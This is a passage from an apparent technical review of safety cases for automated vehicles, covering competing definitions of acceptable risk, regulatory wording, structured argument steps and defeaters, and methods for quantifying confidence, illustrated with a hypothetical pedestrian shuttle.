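| Scenario | Encounters a year | Chance of collision in each | Expected injuries a year |
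| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person with umbrella | 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 |
| Anyone else | 290,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.029 |

The total is 0.229 injuries a year, or roughly one every four years. People with umbrellas make up about 3 per cent of encounters but bear 87 per cent of the risk, so the formula is a good guide to what the developer should fix first.

The product of probability and severity is a poorer guide to what people will accept. An accident that kills 100 people once in 1,000 years and one that kills a single person every ten years both average 0.1 deaths a year, but few people would consider them equally acceptable. The standards define risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, which doesn't require multiplying the two.

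Definitions of safety also differ on whether to assess hazards separately or together. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), car makers following ISO 26262 tend to assess hazards one at a time and consider the vehicle safe if no single hazard is unreasonable. UL 4600 is concerned with the overall risk. If the shuttle had 40 independent hazards, each likely to injure someone once in 400 years, an engineer might accept each one, but together they would injure someone about once a decade.

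UL 4600 also counts more kinds of harm, including damage to property and the environment. But it defines "safe" as having acceptable risk as determined in the safety case, so whoever writes the case largely chooses the standard.

### Four competing top claims

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 doesn't restrict the choice of top claim. The claim may come from stakeholders or an approval authority, or developers may choose it for their own reasons. Four top claims are common for driverless vehicles.

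The phrase **absence of unreasonable risk** comes from ISO 26262. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, uses it as its criterion for release, though Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case. Koopman thinks the criterion is too weak. American regulators order recalls when a defect poses an unreasonable risk, so he takes its absence to mean only that a vehicle is not dangerous enough to recall. He compares it to food, which can be non-toxic without being edible. He describes recalls fairly, but the phrase is more vague than weak, because ISO defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts", and a society could set that standard well above the one for recalls.

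**Positive risk balance** means that automated vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers do. A German government ethics commission made the idea prominent in 2017, when it concluded that licensing automated vehicles was justifiable only if they promised at least to reduce harm compared with human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually state it as a lower fatality rate, and recommends also counting injuries and comparing the vehicle with human drivers under the same conditions, within its operational design domain (ODD).

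Comparing driverless cars fairly with human drivers is difficult. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, a companion paper in the Safety-Critical Systems eJournal, Koopman and Widen imagine a new driverless car on empty streets in fair weather. The human average it has to beat includes 12-year-old cars, snow, dangerous rural roads and drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest.

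They also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 10 per cent fewer deaths than the average human-driven car, but all of the gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver might be worse than a person driving the same new car, yet its developer could still truthfully claim a positive risk balance.

Even with a good baseline, someone has to choose how much safer than the baseline the system must be. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for deploying driverless cars once they are 10 per cent better than human drivers. Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take about a hundredfold improvement.

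**Risk as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP) requires the developer to keep reducing risk until further measures would cost more than is reasonable. Cieslik and colleagues find references to it in UL 4600 and in the British specification PAS 1881. Koopman and Widen think it could be both too strict and too lax for new technology. It can require improvements to a vehicle whose risk is already reasonable. But a developer who had tried everything practicable could also meet ALARP with a dangerous shuttle, for example one that couldn't recognise people under umbrellas because no affordable camera could. In practice, ALARP therefore needs an upper limit above which no amount of effort makes the risk acceptable.

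The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires **performance at least equal to a careful and competent driver**. This standard resembles positive risk balance but excludes drunk, tired and reckless drivers from the comparison. That makes it more demanding. It is also harder to measure, because accident statistics cover all drivers.

Railways and other industries have their own criteria. For example, the French principle GAMAB requires a new system to be generally at least as good as an existing one. This is hard to apply when no comparable system exists.

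### One set of injury figures

A hypothetical city replaces its human-driven taxis with driverless ones. People travel and walk as much as before, and the number of injuries a year involving taxis changes as follows.

| Group | Human-driven | Driverless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Positive risk balance holds if the city counts all injuries equally, since the total fell by a fifth. It may not hold if the city weights injuries by severity. Pedestrians have no seat belts or airbags, so their injuries may be more serious. If the average pedestrian injury is more than three times as serious as the others, the 10 extra pedestrian injuries outweigh the 30 other injuries that the new taxis prevented.

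The table doesn't show how a careful and competent driver would have performed. If such drivers would have avoided 30 of the old taxis' 100 injuries, the benchmark is 70 and the driverless fleet fails. If they would have avoided only 10, the benchmark is 90 and the fleet passes, at least on total injuries.

ALARP also depends on information that isn't in the table. If slowing down near crossings would prevent most of the extra pedestrian injuries and add only a minute to each trip, the developer has probably not done everything reasonably practicable. If every known remedy is prohibitively expensive, the claim may hold even though the extra injuries would continue.

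Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on whether the city considers a 50 per cent rise in pedestrian injuries acceptable. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls, and the fleet fails that standard. Goodall (2021), whom Koopman and Widen quote in the companion paper, similarly argued that vehicles may be unacceptable if they kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though they save 900 lives overall.

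Software can shift risk onto other people without anybody intending it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that recent methods for planning a vehicle's movements minimise risk from the vehicle's own perspective, which may increase the risk to others. For example, a taxi that keeps well clear of lorries might pass closer to cyclists. The paper finds that minimising collective risk instead can make journeys more efficient, because the vehicle can act assertively when others can easily predict what it will do.

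A single top claim about the total would hide the change in pedestrian injuries. Loba and colleagues propose separate "global" and "scenario-based" acceptance criteria. A global criterion would limit injuries across all of the taxis' journeys, while a scenario-based one could limit the risk at pedestrian crossings. The taxis might meet the global criterion but fail the scenario-based one, as the shuttle with the umbrella problem would.

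### Splitting the top claim in two

Some safety researchers would split the safety case for an AI component, near the top of the argument, into two claims with different acceptance criteria. The first is that the component meets a numerical target, with a stated level of confidence. That target might come from positive risk balance. The second is that the risk from the component's failures is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The numerical target sets an upper limit on risk, which ALARP lacks, and ALARP gives the developer a reason to keep improving the component after it reaches the target.

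For the shuttle's pedestrian detector, the numerical claim might be that it misses no more than one person in 10,000 on wet days, with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the detector met that target, the ALARP claim would be false if the developer could still halve the misses at little cost, for example by adding a few thousand pictures of people with umbrellas to the training set.

The two claims also need different evidence. Tests on pictures the developer hasn't used in training can show whether the detector meets the target. For ALARP, the relevant evidence includes records of how the developer trained the detector, looked for weaknesses and stopped when further work brought little improvement. Keeping the claims separate should prevent the common mistake of offering a long list of good practices in place of a measured failure rate.

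Both claims can still be challenged. Engineers don't yet know enough about which measures work best for machine learning to be sure that a developer has tried the right ones, and the target is only as good as the human baseline used to set it. Making both claims also wouldn't protect the pedestrians in the taxi example unless the developer set a separate target for them.

### Harms that current definitions miss

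The criteria so far mostly concern people whom a vehicle might hit. Koopman and Widen argue that this is too narrow, citing incidents on American roads. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Some robotaxis had stopped because they couldn't handle a situation safely. Stopping lowered their own risk of a crash, but a stationary car in front of a fire engine can endanger people several streets away. None of the reports definitively showed that anyone came to harm.

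They trace the problem to four jobs that human drivers used to do and existing definitions largely take for granted.

Developers can't list everything a vehicle will encounter. One robotaxi following a long, jointed bus tracked only the front half and drove into the back half. If there are very many such unusual situations, each extremely rare, a developer may be unable to find enough of them before launch.

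One claim is that the vehicle stays within its operating limits. A driverless vehicle has no human driver to notice when conditions become too dangerous, so it has to recognise this itself. A system trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothing may not even recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

**Fitting in with everyone else.** Robotaxis have blocked fire engines, dragged fallen power lines down a street and driven into wet concrete. When a concert overloaded the mobile phone network, a group of robotaxis became stranded on a street unrelated to the concert.

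**Obeying legal and ethical limits.** Tesla recalled a driving automation system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Koopman and Widen argue that even if a study showed that rolling through reduced rear-end collisions, many people would still find it unreasonable to program a car to break traffic law.

Some of the incidents support the argument better than others. The collision with the bus was an ordinary crash caused by a weakness in the software, which ISO 21448 already covers. The same is arguably true of the worst incident on the list, in which a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of the person and then dragged them while pulling over. These cases suggest that developers applied existing ideas badly. The blocked fire engines are better evidence that the existing ideas are too narrow, because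 a vehicle can block a fire engine while meeting every requirement about its own crashes.

This paper introduced Koopman's definition of a safety case in terms of safety constraints, along with new definitions of the underlying terms. A loss is any adverse outcome, including harm to animals, property, the environment or society. Risk combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with its importance to stakeholders. A system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints, which may include a positive risk balance and the absence of unreasonable risk. In the taxi example, the city could set one constraint on total injuries and another requiring that no group be worse off. The fleet would meet the first but not the second, so it would not be acceptable.

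They also drop the words "in a given environment" from the definition. Without those words, the shuttle's developer would also have to show what happens if a snow shower starts when the shuttle is halfway to the hospital, even though its ODD excludes snow.

### Objections to a wider meaning of safety

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, agree that purely physical definitions are too narrow but doubt that the field needs this remedy. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, already defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so blocking a fire engine is a risk if keeping fire engines moving is an objective. They also think "loss" adds complexity by describing the effects of harm instead of the harm itself. They would keep "harm" and extend it to violations of what stakeholders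 value, such as physical wellbeing, mobility or respect for the law.

These proposals differ little in practice, since under either one somebody has to ask the fire department what it needs. But Koopman and Widen give a good reason not to just reinterpret the existing words, which is that a company that mainly wants to comply has a strong incentive to choose the reading that costs it least. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people, and a company that chose the cheapest reading of that definition would have little reason to consider delays to fire engines.

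A more serious difficulty is deciding how far the claim should extend. Koopman and Widen's examples include robotaxis that draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. Total transport deaths could then rise even if each robotaxi drove as well as a person. This matters, but the shuttle's developer can't predict what commuters will do or control bus fares, so a town council is better placed to weigh it. For some wider effects, Koopman and Widen suggest simple rules of behaviour in place of a full analysis, such as leaving the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on. An engineer can test whether a vehicle follows that rule, but no similar rule would prevent passengers from switching from buses to robotaxis.

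Constraints can also lead to more injuries overall. If the city rejects the driverless taxis because pedestrians are worse off, it spares ten pedestrians from injury each year, but 30 other people suffer injuries that the taxis would have prevented. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints may reduce the net benefit, and possibly even net safety. A definition can require the developer to disclose such a trade-off, but the people affected may still disagree about whether to make it.

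### What regulators mean by "safe"

Laws on automated driving are also ambiguous about safety. Nolte and colleagues reviewed rules from the UN, the EU, Germany and the UK and found that none of them explicitly defines both safety and risk. They sorted the wording by whether it implies absolute safety (no risk at all) or relative safety (a tolerable amount of risk). Engineers nearly always mean relative safety, but dictionaries tend to define safety as absolute. The Cambridge Dictionary, for example, describes it as not being "in danger or at risk".

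UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 consistently use a relative standard. Both require vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk, and define a risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. They therefore define one of the four top claims in terms of another. Because the test is the overall level of risk, a regulator who adds the groups together in the taxi example could accept figures that a regulator who looks at each group would reject.

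German rules are less consistent. The regulation on approving autonomous vehicles could be read as setting three different thresholds. It requires authorities to revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", which, read literally, would keep every vehicle off the road, including the shuttle with its one expected injury every four years. Another paragraph allows the general level of risk that is typical of local traffic, and a third requires tests showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. Nolte and colleagues think another clause, on weighing one harm against another, might allow a more lenient reading, but they aren't sure that this reading would be legally valid.

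The German regulation also mixes up sources of danger. At junctions, it requires a gap of more than three seconds before a possible collision, and it lets manufacturers who deviate from this rely on ISO 26262. Choosing too small a gap is a poor driving decision that needn't involve a malfunction, so ISO 21448 would be the appropriate standard.

Nolte and colleagues found the UK Act the most consistent. It requires vehicles to travel to an "acceptably safe standard" and leaves ministers to set the principles that determine that standard. The Act doesn't define harm, but Nolte and colleagues infer three kinds from its text: death or injury, breaches of traffic rules, and inconvenience to the public. On that reading, a robotaxi that blocks a street without touching anyone could count against its operator in Britain, whereas the UN and EU rules focus mostly on physical harm to people.

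## Arguments: why one statement supports another

Once a developer has settled what its claim means, it has to show why anyone should believe it. Engineers call this the argument, but they use the word more loosely than "claim" or "evidence". It can mean the whole tree of claims (as in GSN), a single inference (as in a CAE argument box), or the prose that explains the tree.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines arguments most narrowly, as "bridging rules" that connect subclaims or evidence to a claim. *Assurance 2.0* calls this inference an "argument step" and uses "argument" for the whole tree. It also calls for a written justification for every step, and many engineers would call that justification an argument too.

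The ambiguity of "argument" causes trouble when a reviewer reports that "the argument is weak". If she means one inference, the developer may need to add only one more claim. If she means the whole tree of claims, the developer may have to rebuild the case. If she means the prose, an afternoon of editing might be enough. "Step" is a better word for a single inference.

### Five kinds of step

In a free-form diagram, an author can connect any claim to any other. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) analysed the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps, called blocks. CAE has five blocks, and each needs a warrant, which CAE authors write as a side claim. The definitions below follow Bloomfield and colleagues, with examples from the shuttle.

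| Block | What it does | Shuttle example | What the warrant must establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concretion | Makes part of a claim more precise | "No unreasonable risk" becomes "fails to yield in at most one in 10,000 encounters" | One failure in 10,000 is few enough |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | Yielding becomes detecting, deciding and stopping | The parts are complete and together amount to the whole |
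| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | The prototype's stopping distance stands in for that of the shuttle in service | The two vehicles are alike in everything that affects braking |
| Calculation or proof | Computes or proves a value | Speed, reaction time and deceleration give a stopping distance of 9 metres | The formula applies and the inputs are right |
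| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim directly to evidence | The braking report supports "every trial ended within 10 metres" | The report is an accurate record of the trials |

Some warrants are much harder to justify than others. An engineer can check the stopping-distance formula in a few minutes, but no test can establish that a rate of one failure in 10,000 is low enough.

Justifying a warrant may also take more work than the rest of the step. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses a teaching example by Michael Holloway of NASA, in which a teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The case that Tim is a safe driver has four subclaims: he meets all the legal requirements, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is likely to make him drive worse than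 usual. The father could accept all four and still wonder whether they are enough to show that Tim is a safe driver.

Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write a separate "theory" of young men's driving, with accident statistics and risk factors. The safety case would then cite this theory to justify choosing those four subclaims. This keeps the diagram short and lets people who know the subject review the theory. The case must still show that the theory applies to this trip. If the theory is based on daytime driving and the game ends at midnight, the father has good reason to hesitate.

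### Splitting the shuttle's claim

The shuttle's developer wants to support the claim that the shuttle yields to people at the six crossings. Different teams built the cameras, the planning software and the brakes, so it splits the claim into detecting, deciding and stopping:

- The shuttle detects anyone on or waiting at a crossing from at least 15 metres away.
- Within half a second of detecting someone, it commands the brakes.
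- It halts within 7 metres of that command.

The shuttle covers 2.8 metres in that half second, so it stops within 9.8 metres of detecting someone, with about 5 metres to spare. This works only because somebody chose figures that fit together. If the planning team had been allowed 1.5 seconds, the shuttle would have travelled 8.3 metres before braking and stopped after 15.3 metres, 30 centimetres inside the crossing, even though every team had met its target.

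The split also leaves out the case where the shuttle moves off while an elderly man is still halfway across. The shuttle detected him, decided to yield and stopped, so all three subclaims are true even though it did not fully yield. The gap exists because nobody argued that detecting, deciding and stopping are enough to count as yielding.

The developer would do better to derive the subclaims from the definition of a failure than to add a fourth, that the shuttle stays stopped until the person is across, without checking whether others are missing. A failure occurs when the shuttle enters the crossing before the person is across. If the shuttle had stopped before it entered, it failed to stay stopped. If it had not stopped, then it detected the person too late, or it detected them in time but commanded the brakes too late, or it commanded the brakes in time but they failed to stop it. Whether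 the shuttle stopped, whether it detected the person in time and whether it commanded the brakes in time are all yes-or-no questions, so every failure belongs to one of these four groups.

The developer can now write the warrant as a side claim: "Every failure to yield is a failure to detect, decide, stop or stay stopped, and the distances allowed for detecting, deciding and stopping fit together." The developer can also divide the permitted failure rate of one in 10,000 encounters among the four subclaims, for example by allowing one failure in 40,000 encounters for each.

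The wording of the subclaims still matters. If a lorry pushes the stationary shuttle into the crossing, the shuttle has failed to stay stopped, and tests of its software could not have ruled that out.

Most side claims are harder to establish than this one, which follows from a definition and some arithmetic. For a claim split by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby want the side claim to establish that the team has identified every hazard and considered the hazards both individually and in combination. Suppose a wet road lengthens the shuttle's total stopping distance to 12.8 metres, and low sun shortens its detection distance to 12 metres. The shuttle can cope with either hazard alone, but if low sun follows a shower, it needs 12.8 metres to stop and has only 12.

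### Deductive and inductive steps

The shuttle's step is deductive when it includes the side claim, which means that the claim above must be true if the subclaims and the side claim are all true. Without the side claim, the step is inductive. The subclaims make it likely that the shuttle yields, but they could all be true while it drives at the man on the crossing.

Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the Californian research institute SRI International, built their Assurance 2.0 framework around the distinction between deductive and inductive reasoning. *Assurance 2.0* calls for reasoning that is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They argue that every inductive step contains an unstated doubt. Making the step deductive forces the author to state that doubt as a side claim that others can challenge.

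The logic is simple. A side claim establishes that the subclaims imply the parent claim:

side claim → (subclaims → parent claim)

This is equivalent to:

(side claim and subclaims) → parent claim

Logically, the side claim is one more premise. Authors write it separately because doubts are often about completeness and scope. An author who can't yet make a step deductive can add an unsupported side claim, such as "something missing here", as a reminder.

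The conclusion of a safety case remains uncertain even when the reasoning is deductive, because the premises are only plausible. Philosophers call deductive reasoning from plausible premises "natural language deductivism". Trudy Govier coined the term as a criticism, because she thought it misrepresented how people argue informally. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the label "with pride", replying that a safety case isn't an ordinary debate.

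Their reply is reasonable for the upper part of the tree, but the bottom still depends on induction. However many braking trials succeed, the next one could fail. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and treat the step from evidence to claim as a premise, which people must judge by the weight of the evidence.

### Defeaters and when to stop doubting

In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer records an objection by attaching a defeater to the part of the case she doubts. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false, such as a video of the shuttle failing to yield. An undermining defeater casts doubt on evidence, for example because every dummy in the detection tests wore bright clothing. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference, as in the elderly man's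 case. The terms aren't settled, and *Assurance 2.0* also counts insufficient evidence as undercutting.

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) allow an objection to start as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here". Until someone resolves it, their software treats the challenged node as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, including the top claim.

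Suppose a reviewer suspects that the shuttle loses track of people who stand still, and attaches this defeater to the subclaim about staying stopped. Engineers replay the recordings of 2,000 stops. If the shuttle never lost track of anyone, they may be able to refute the defeater and keep it in the case as a comment for later reviewers with the same doubt. If the shuttle lost track of three people, the defeater is sustained. The developer must then change the case and probably the shuttle too, perhaps by adding a monitor that keeps the brakes on until the crossing is clear, unless the risk is insignificant enough to accept as a residual risk. Driving at three people in 2,000 stops would be too serious to accept.

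A defeater can itself have a defeater. For example, someone might object that all 2,000 recordings came from sunny days. Each new defeater has to raise a different concern, because simply denying a defeater that denies a claim only restates the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that work on a justification can stop when it is "indefeasible", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Small doubts may remain if someone has examined them and judged them acceptable, both individually and together. For example, ten minor warnings from a program that checks code may be tolerable where 100 would not be.

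However, developers can't examine doubts nobody has had. Before anyone thought of umbrellas, a careful team could have answered every objection on its list and declared the shuttle's case indefeasible. *Assurance 2.0* acknowledges that a case with unknown doubts isn't indefeasible, so in practice a reviewer can check only how hard the team looked for doubts. Counting defeaters is a poor way to do that, because developers can pad the list with trivial variations. A better method from the same paper is to have a separate team write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

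### An application to self-driving vehicles

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to vehicles with end-to-end AI, in which a learned system turns sensor data into driving decisions without separate hand-designed stages. The paper comes from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a London company that develops such systems.

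End-to-end AI makes the shuttle's split into detecting, deciding and stopping harder to use. The developer can still define all three, but the first two no longer correspond to components that separate teams can build and test. Bloomfield and Rushby had already warned that it may be infeasible to find reasons for trusting a machine-learning system after the fact, because it lacks a design from which to derive them.

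Chen and colleagues therefore split the case into three phases of the vehicle's development: requirements engineering, verification and validation, and post-deployment. They divide each phase into the stages of its development lifecycle, and examine each stage under six headings borrowed from manufacturing quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Authors fill in Excel templates, which software can use to draw the diagrams.

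The paper proposes this scheme because it finds that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to make a decomposition complete and offers too little practical help with measuring confidence, managing residual doubts and handling defeaters. These criticisms are fair. Bloomfield and Rushby require a side claim about completeness, but whoever writes the safety case still has to find the parts.

The new scheme's completeness is more doubtful. Its three phases and six headings give a team at least 18 places to look for problems, which should prevent it from forgetting, say, the people who label its training pictures. But even with a complete set of headings, the team could miss problems under each one, for example by filling in every box about its training pictures without thinking of umbrellas.

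### Whether structure hides weak premises

Chen and colleagues also repeat the criticism that diagram notations such as GSN and CAE show how an argument is structured but not whether anyone has validated its content. Teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

More formal arguments could make this worse. Software can largely guarantee that an argument is valid by using the same node as the conclusion of one step and a premise of the next, but people still have to judge whether the argument is also sound. A busy official may see a flawless structure and assume that somebody has checked the premises just as carefully.

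For example, the shuttle's case might include the side claim "The training pictures represent the people on the route", supported by minutes of a meeting where a competent team reviewed the pictures. Even if every step above that claim were deductive, the shuttle would still miss people with umbrellas.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that deductive steps leave doubts "nowhere to hide". Someone writing a looser case might not have stated the assumption that the pictures represented the people on the route. Once it is stated, a reviewer can question it by asking how many of the pictures show rain.

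This is a good answer if somebody reads the side claims. Their software treats a step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater, so a reviewer who runs out of time leaves the same record as one who checked everything and agreed. They chose defeaters over a box for reviewers to tick because a defeater records the reason for an objection, but a town council would probably want both the defeaters and the box.

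An ordinary word can also change meaning between claims, and software can miss the change. In the claim about detecting, "detects" might mean that the autonomous system's software has noticed an object, while in the claim about deciding it might mean that the software has recognised a person. The steps would then appear to fit together when they don't. Bloomfield and Rushby found that many assurance arguments use words inconsistently, and were exploring whether large language models could rewrite claims in more consistent terms.

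### Confidence in numbers

Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims and the developer is 95 per cent confident in each. Confidence here is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and is separate from the shuttle's failure rate. If the subclaims are independent, confidence that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all ten, the developer would need about 99.5 per cent confidence in each.

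If the subclaims are not independent, confidence that all ten are true could be higher or lower, but it can't be below 0.50. If there are 100 equally likely ways the world might be, each subclaim is false in five of them. In the worst case, no two subclaims are false in the same world, so 50 worlds each have one false subclaim and all ten are true in the other 50. In the best case, all ten are false in the same five worlds, and confidence is 0.95.

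These calculations become less useful as the argument grows, because each added subclaim lowers the result. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either formula for general use, and now choose a formula based on how the subclaims are related. In their example, a developer has confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in three subclaims.

| Relationship between subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in parent claim |
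| --- | --- | --- |
| All needed, dependence unknown | One minus the sum of the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal share of the circumstances | Average | 0.85 |
| Each is an independent reason for the same conclusion | One minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

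The fourth row treats the three figures as confidence within each subclaim's own share of the circumstances. The third row also requires the probability of each later subclaim if the earlier ones are true, taken to be 0.89 and 0.95. The answers still range from slightly above 0.5 to nearly 1, so choosing the right relationship matters at least as much as estimating the individual figures.

Each of the shuttle's four subclaims after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true. If the developer is 95 per cent confident in detection, 98 per cent confident in deciding given detection, 99 per cent confident in stopping given both, and 97 per cent confident that the shuttle then stays stopped, its confidence in all four is the product, about 89 per cent. The developer must then multiply this figure by its confidence in the side claim.

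Averaging confidence across conditions can overstate confidence in the overall claim. Suppose the developer is 99 per cent confident that the shuttle is safe on dry days and 50 per cent confident that it is safe on wet ones, and a third of days are wet. The weighted average, about 83 per cent, is a sensible answer for a day picked at random. But over a year the shuttle will run in both kinds of weather, and confidence that it is safe in both can't exceed 50 per cent.

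Multiplying by confidence in the side claim can also give odd results. In another of their examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate automated analysis gives 90 per cent. Together these would give 99.5 per cent if they were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply this by 90 per cent confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get about 89.5 per cent, which is lower than testing alone gave, even though the analysis added support. The result is best read as a cautious minimum.

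Numbers can avoid the ambiguity of words, but people can also trust them too much. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a serious failure. Before the *Challenger* disaster, managers trusted numerical risk estimates over engineers' worries about rubber seals in cold weather.

### Belief functions and Bayesian networks

A single probability doesn't distinguish mixed evidence from no evidence. An engineer might be 50 per cent confident in a sensor because half of its tests failed, or because nobody has tested it. Belief functions, from a theory developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, distinguish these two cases. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of an observer who assigns 0.2 to an indicator light being on and 0.5 to its being off, and leaves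 the remaining 0.3 uncommitted.

In their own model of a safety case, Guiochet and colleagues set disbelief to zero, so whatever isn't confidence is uncertainty. They also allow for doubt about each inference. If B and C are alternative reasons for A, then:

g(A) = p·g(B) + q·g(C) − p·q·g(B)·g(C)

Here g is confidence in a claim, and p and q are confidence in the inferences from B and C. With complete trust in both inferences, confidence of 0.5 in B and 0.75 in C gives 0.875 in A, which is one minus the product of the doubts (1 − 0.5 × 0.25). The model also shows how much the result changes when someone trusts an inference less.

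Researchers are still developing methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which represents each opinion as amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and carries these from one element of the argument to the next. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods may be suitable for assessing evidence but not the reasoning built on it. They would first use defeaters to deal with disbelief, and calculate confidence only once the case has no unresolved objections.

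Bayesian networks account for dependence between factors. An analyst draws an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences and supplies the conditional probabilities, and software calculates the remaining probabilities. Suppose the shuttle's detection and braking reports are each 95 per cent likely to be right, but both rely on the same distance-measuring instrument. There is a 4 per cent chance that this instrument is faulty, which would make both reports wrong. The chance that both are right is then 94 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if they were independent.

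In that case the shared instrument helps, because the developer needs both reports to be right. A shared weakness would do harm if the two reports were alternative reasons for one claim, because the chance that both were wrong would be about 4 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if they were independent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise developers not to assume that failures are independent, and to use experimental data on correlation where possible.

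Bayesian networks can also show where to improve a case. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, incorrect software has a 33 per cent chance of passing its tests, partly because the method for judging test results is poor. Requiring a specification that engineers can test more easily cuts this to 13 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they plucked the input figures "from the air" and value the comparison more than the numbers. Software can't derive such a network from the argument diagram alone, because the diagram doesn't show which subclaims share an instrument.

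### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested whether 12 proposed techniques give sensible answers, and found counterexamples to nine. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for modification. Where they could, they made the counterexamples by changing only a few details of the examples in the original proposals, so it is hard to argue that they misused the techniques.

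One method used belief functions to assess an argument that a system's hazards were under control. With 21 hazards and good evidence for each, it gave the top claim a score of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard very poor. The score fell only to 0.765, and the method still accepted the argument. When they also relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.079 and the method rejected the argument, even though the relabelling changed nothing about the system or the evidence.

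Another method used a Bayesian network to calculate confidence in a system's safety, based on the argument that its developers had eliminated two hazards. Reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered the calculated confidence in safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. The second result is too high for anyone who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete.

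A third method rated hazard records partly by whether a different person had checked them and whether information existed about the staff's competence. Hazard records from two engineers with a long history of incompetence could score very well, because evidence of their incompetence counted as information about competence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these problems because they check the logic before calculating anything. A reviewer would reject the argument with very poor evidence for one hazard, so an average could not hide that poor evidence. Their formula also multiplies by confidence in the side claim that the list is complete, so 0.1 per cent confidence in the list would give less than 0.1 per cent confidence in safety.

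Bloomfield and Rushby are less persuasive about relabelling. Two subclaims with confidence of 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. Splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because confidence in each smaller piece would normally be lower. Their own weighted formula gives a better answer. If the pieces share the original subclaim's weight, the result stays at 72.5 per cent however many there are.

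Avoiding known counterexamples doesn't show that a method is accurate. Graydon and Holloway found little evidence for the 12 proposals beyond illustrative examples. One team had compared its method with the judgements of 31 master's students, but had used the same data to set the method's parameters. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its approach would produce more accurate assessments, but the survey didn't test whether it did.

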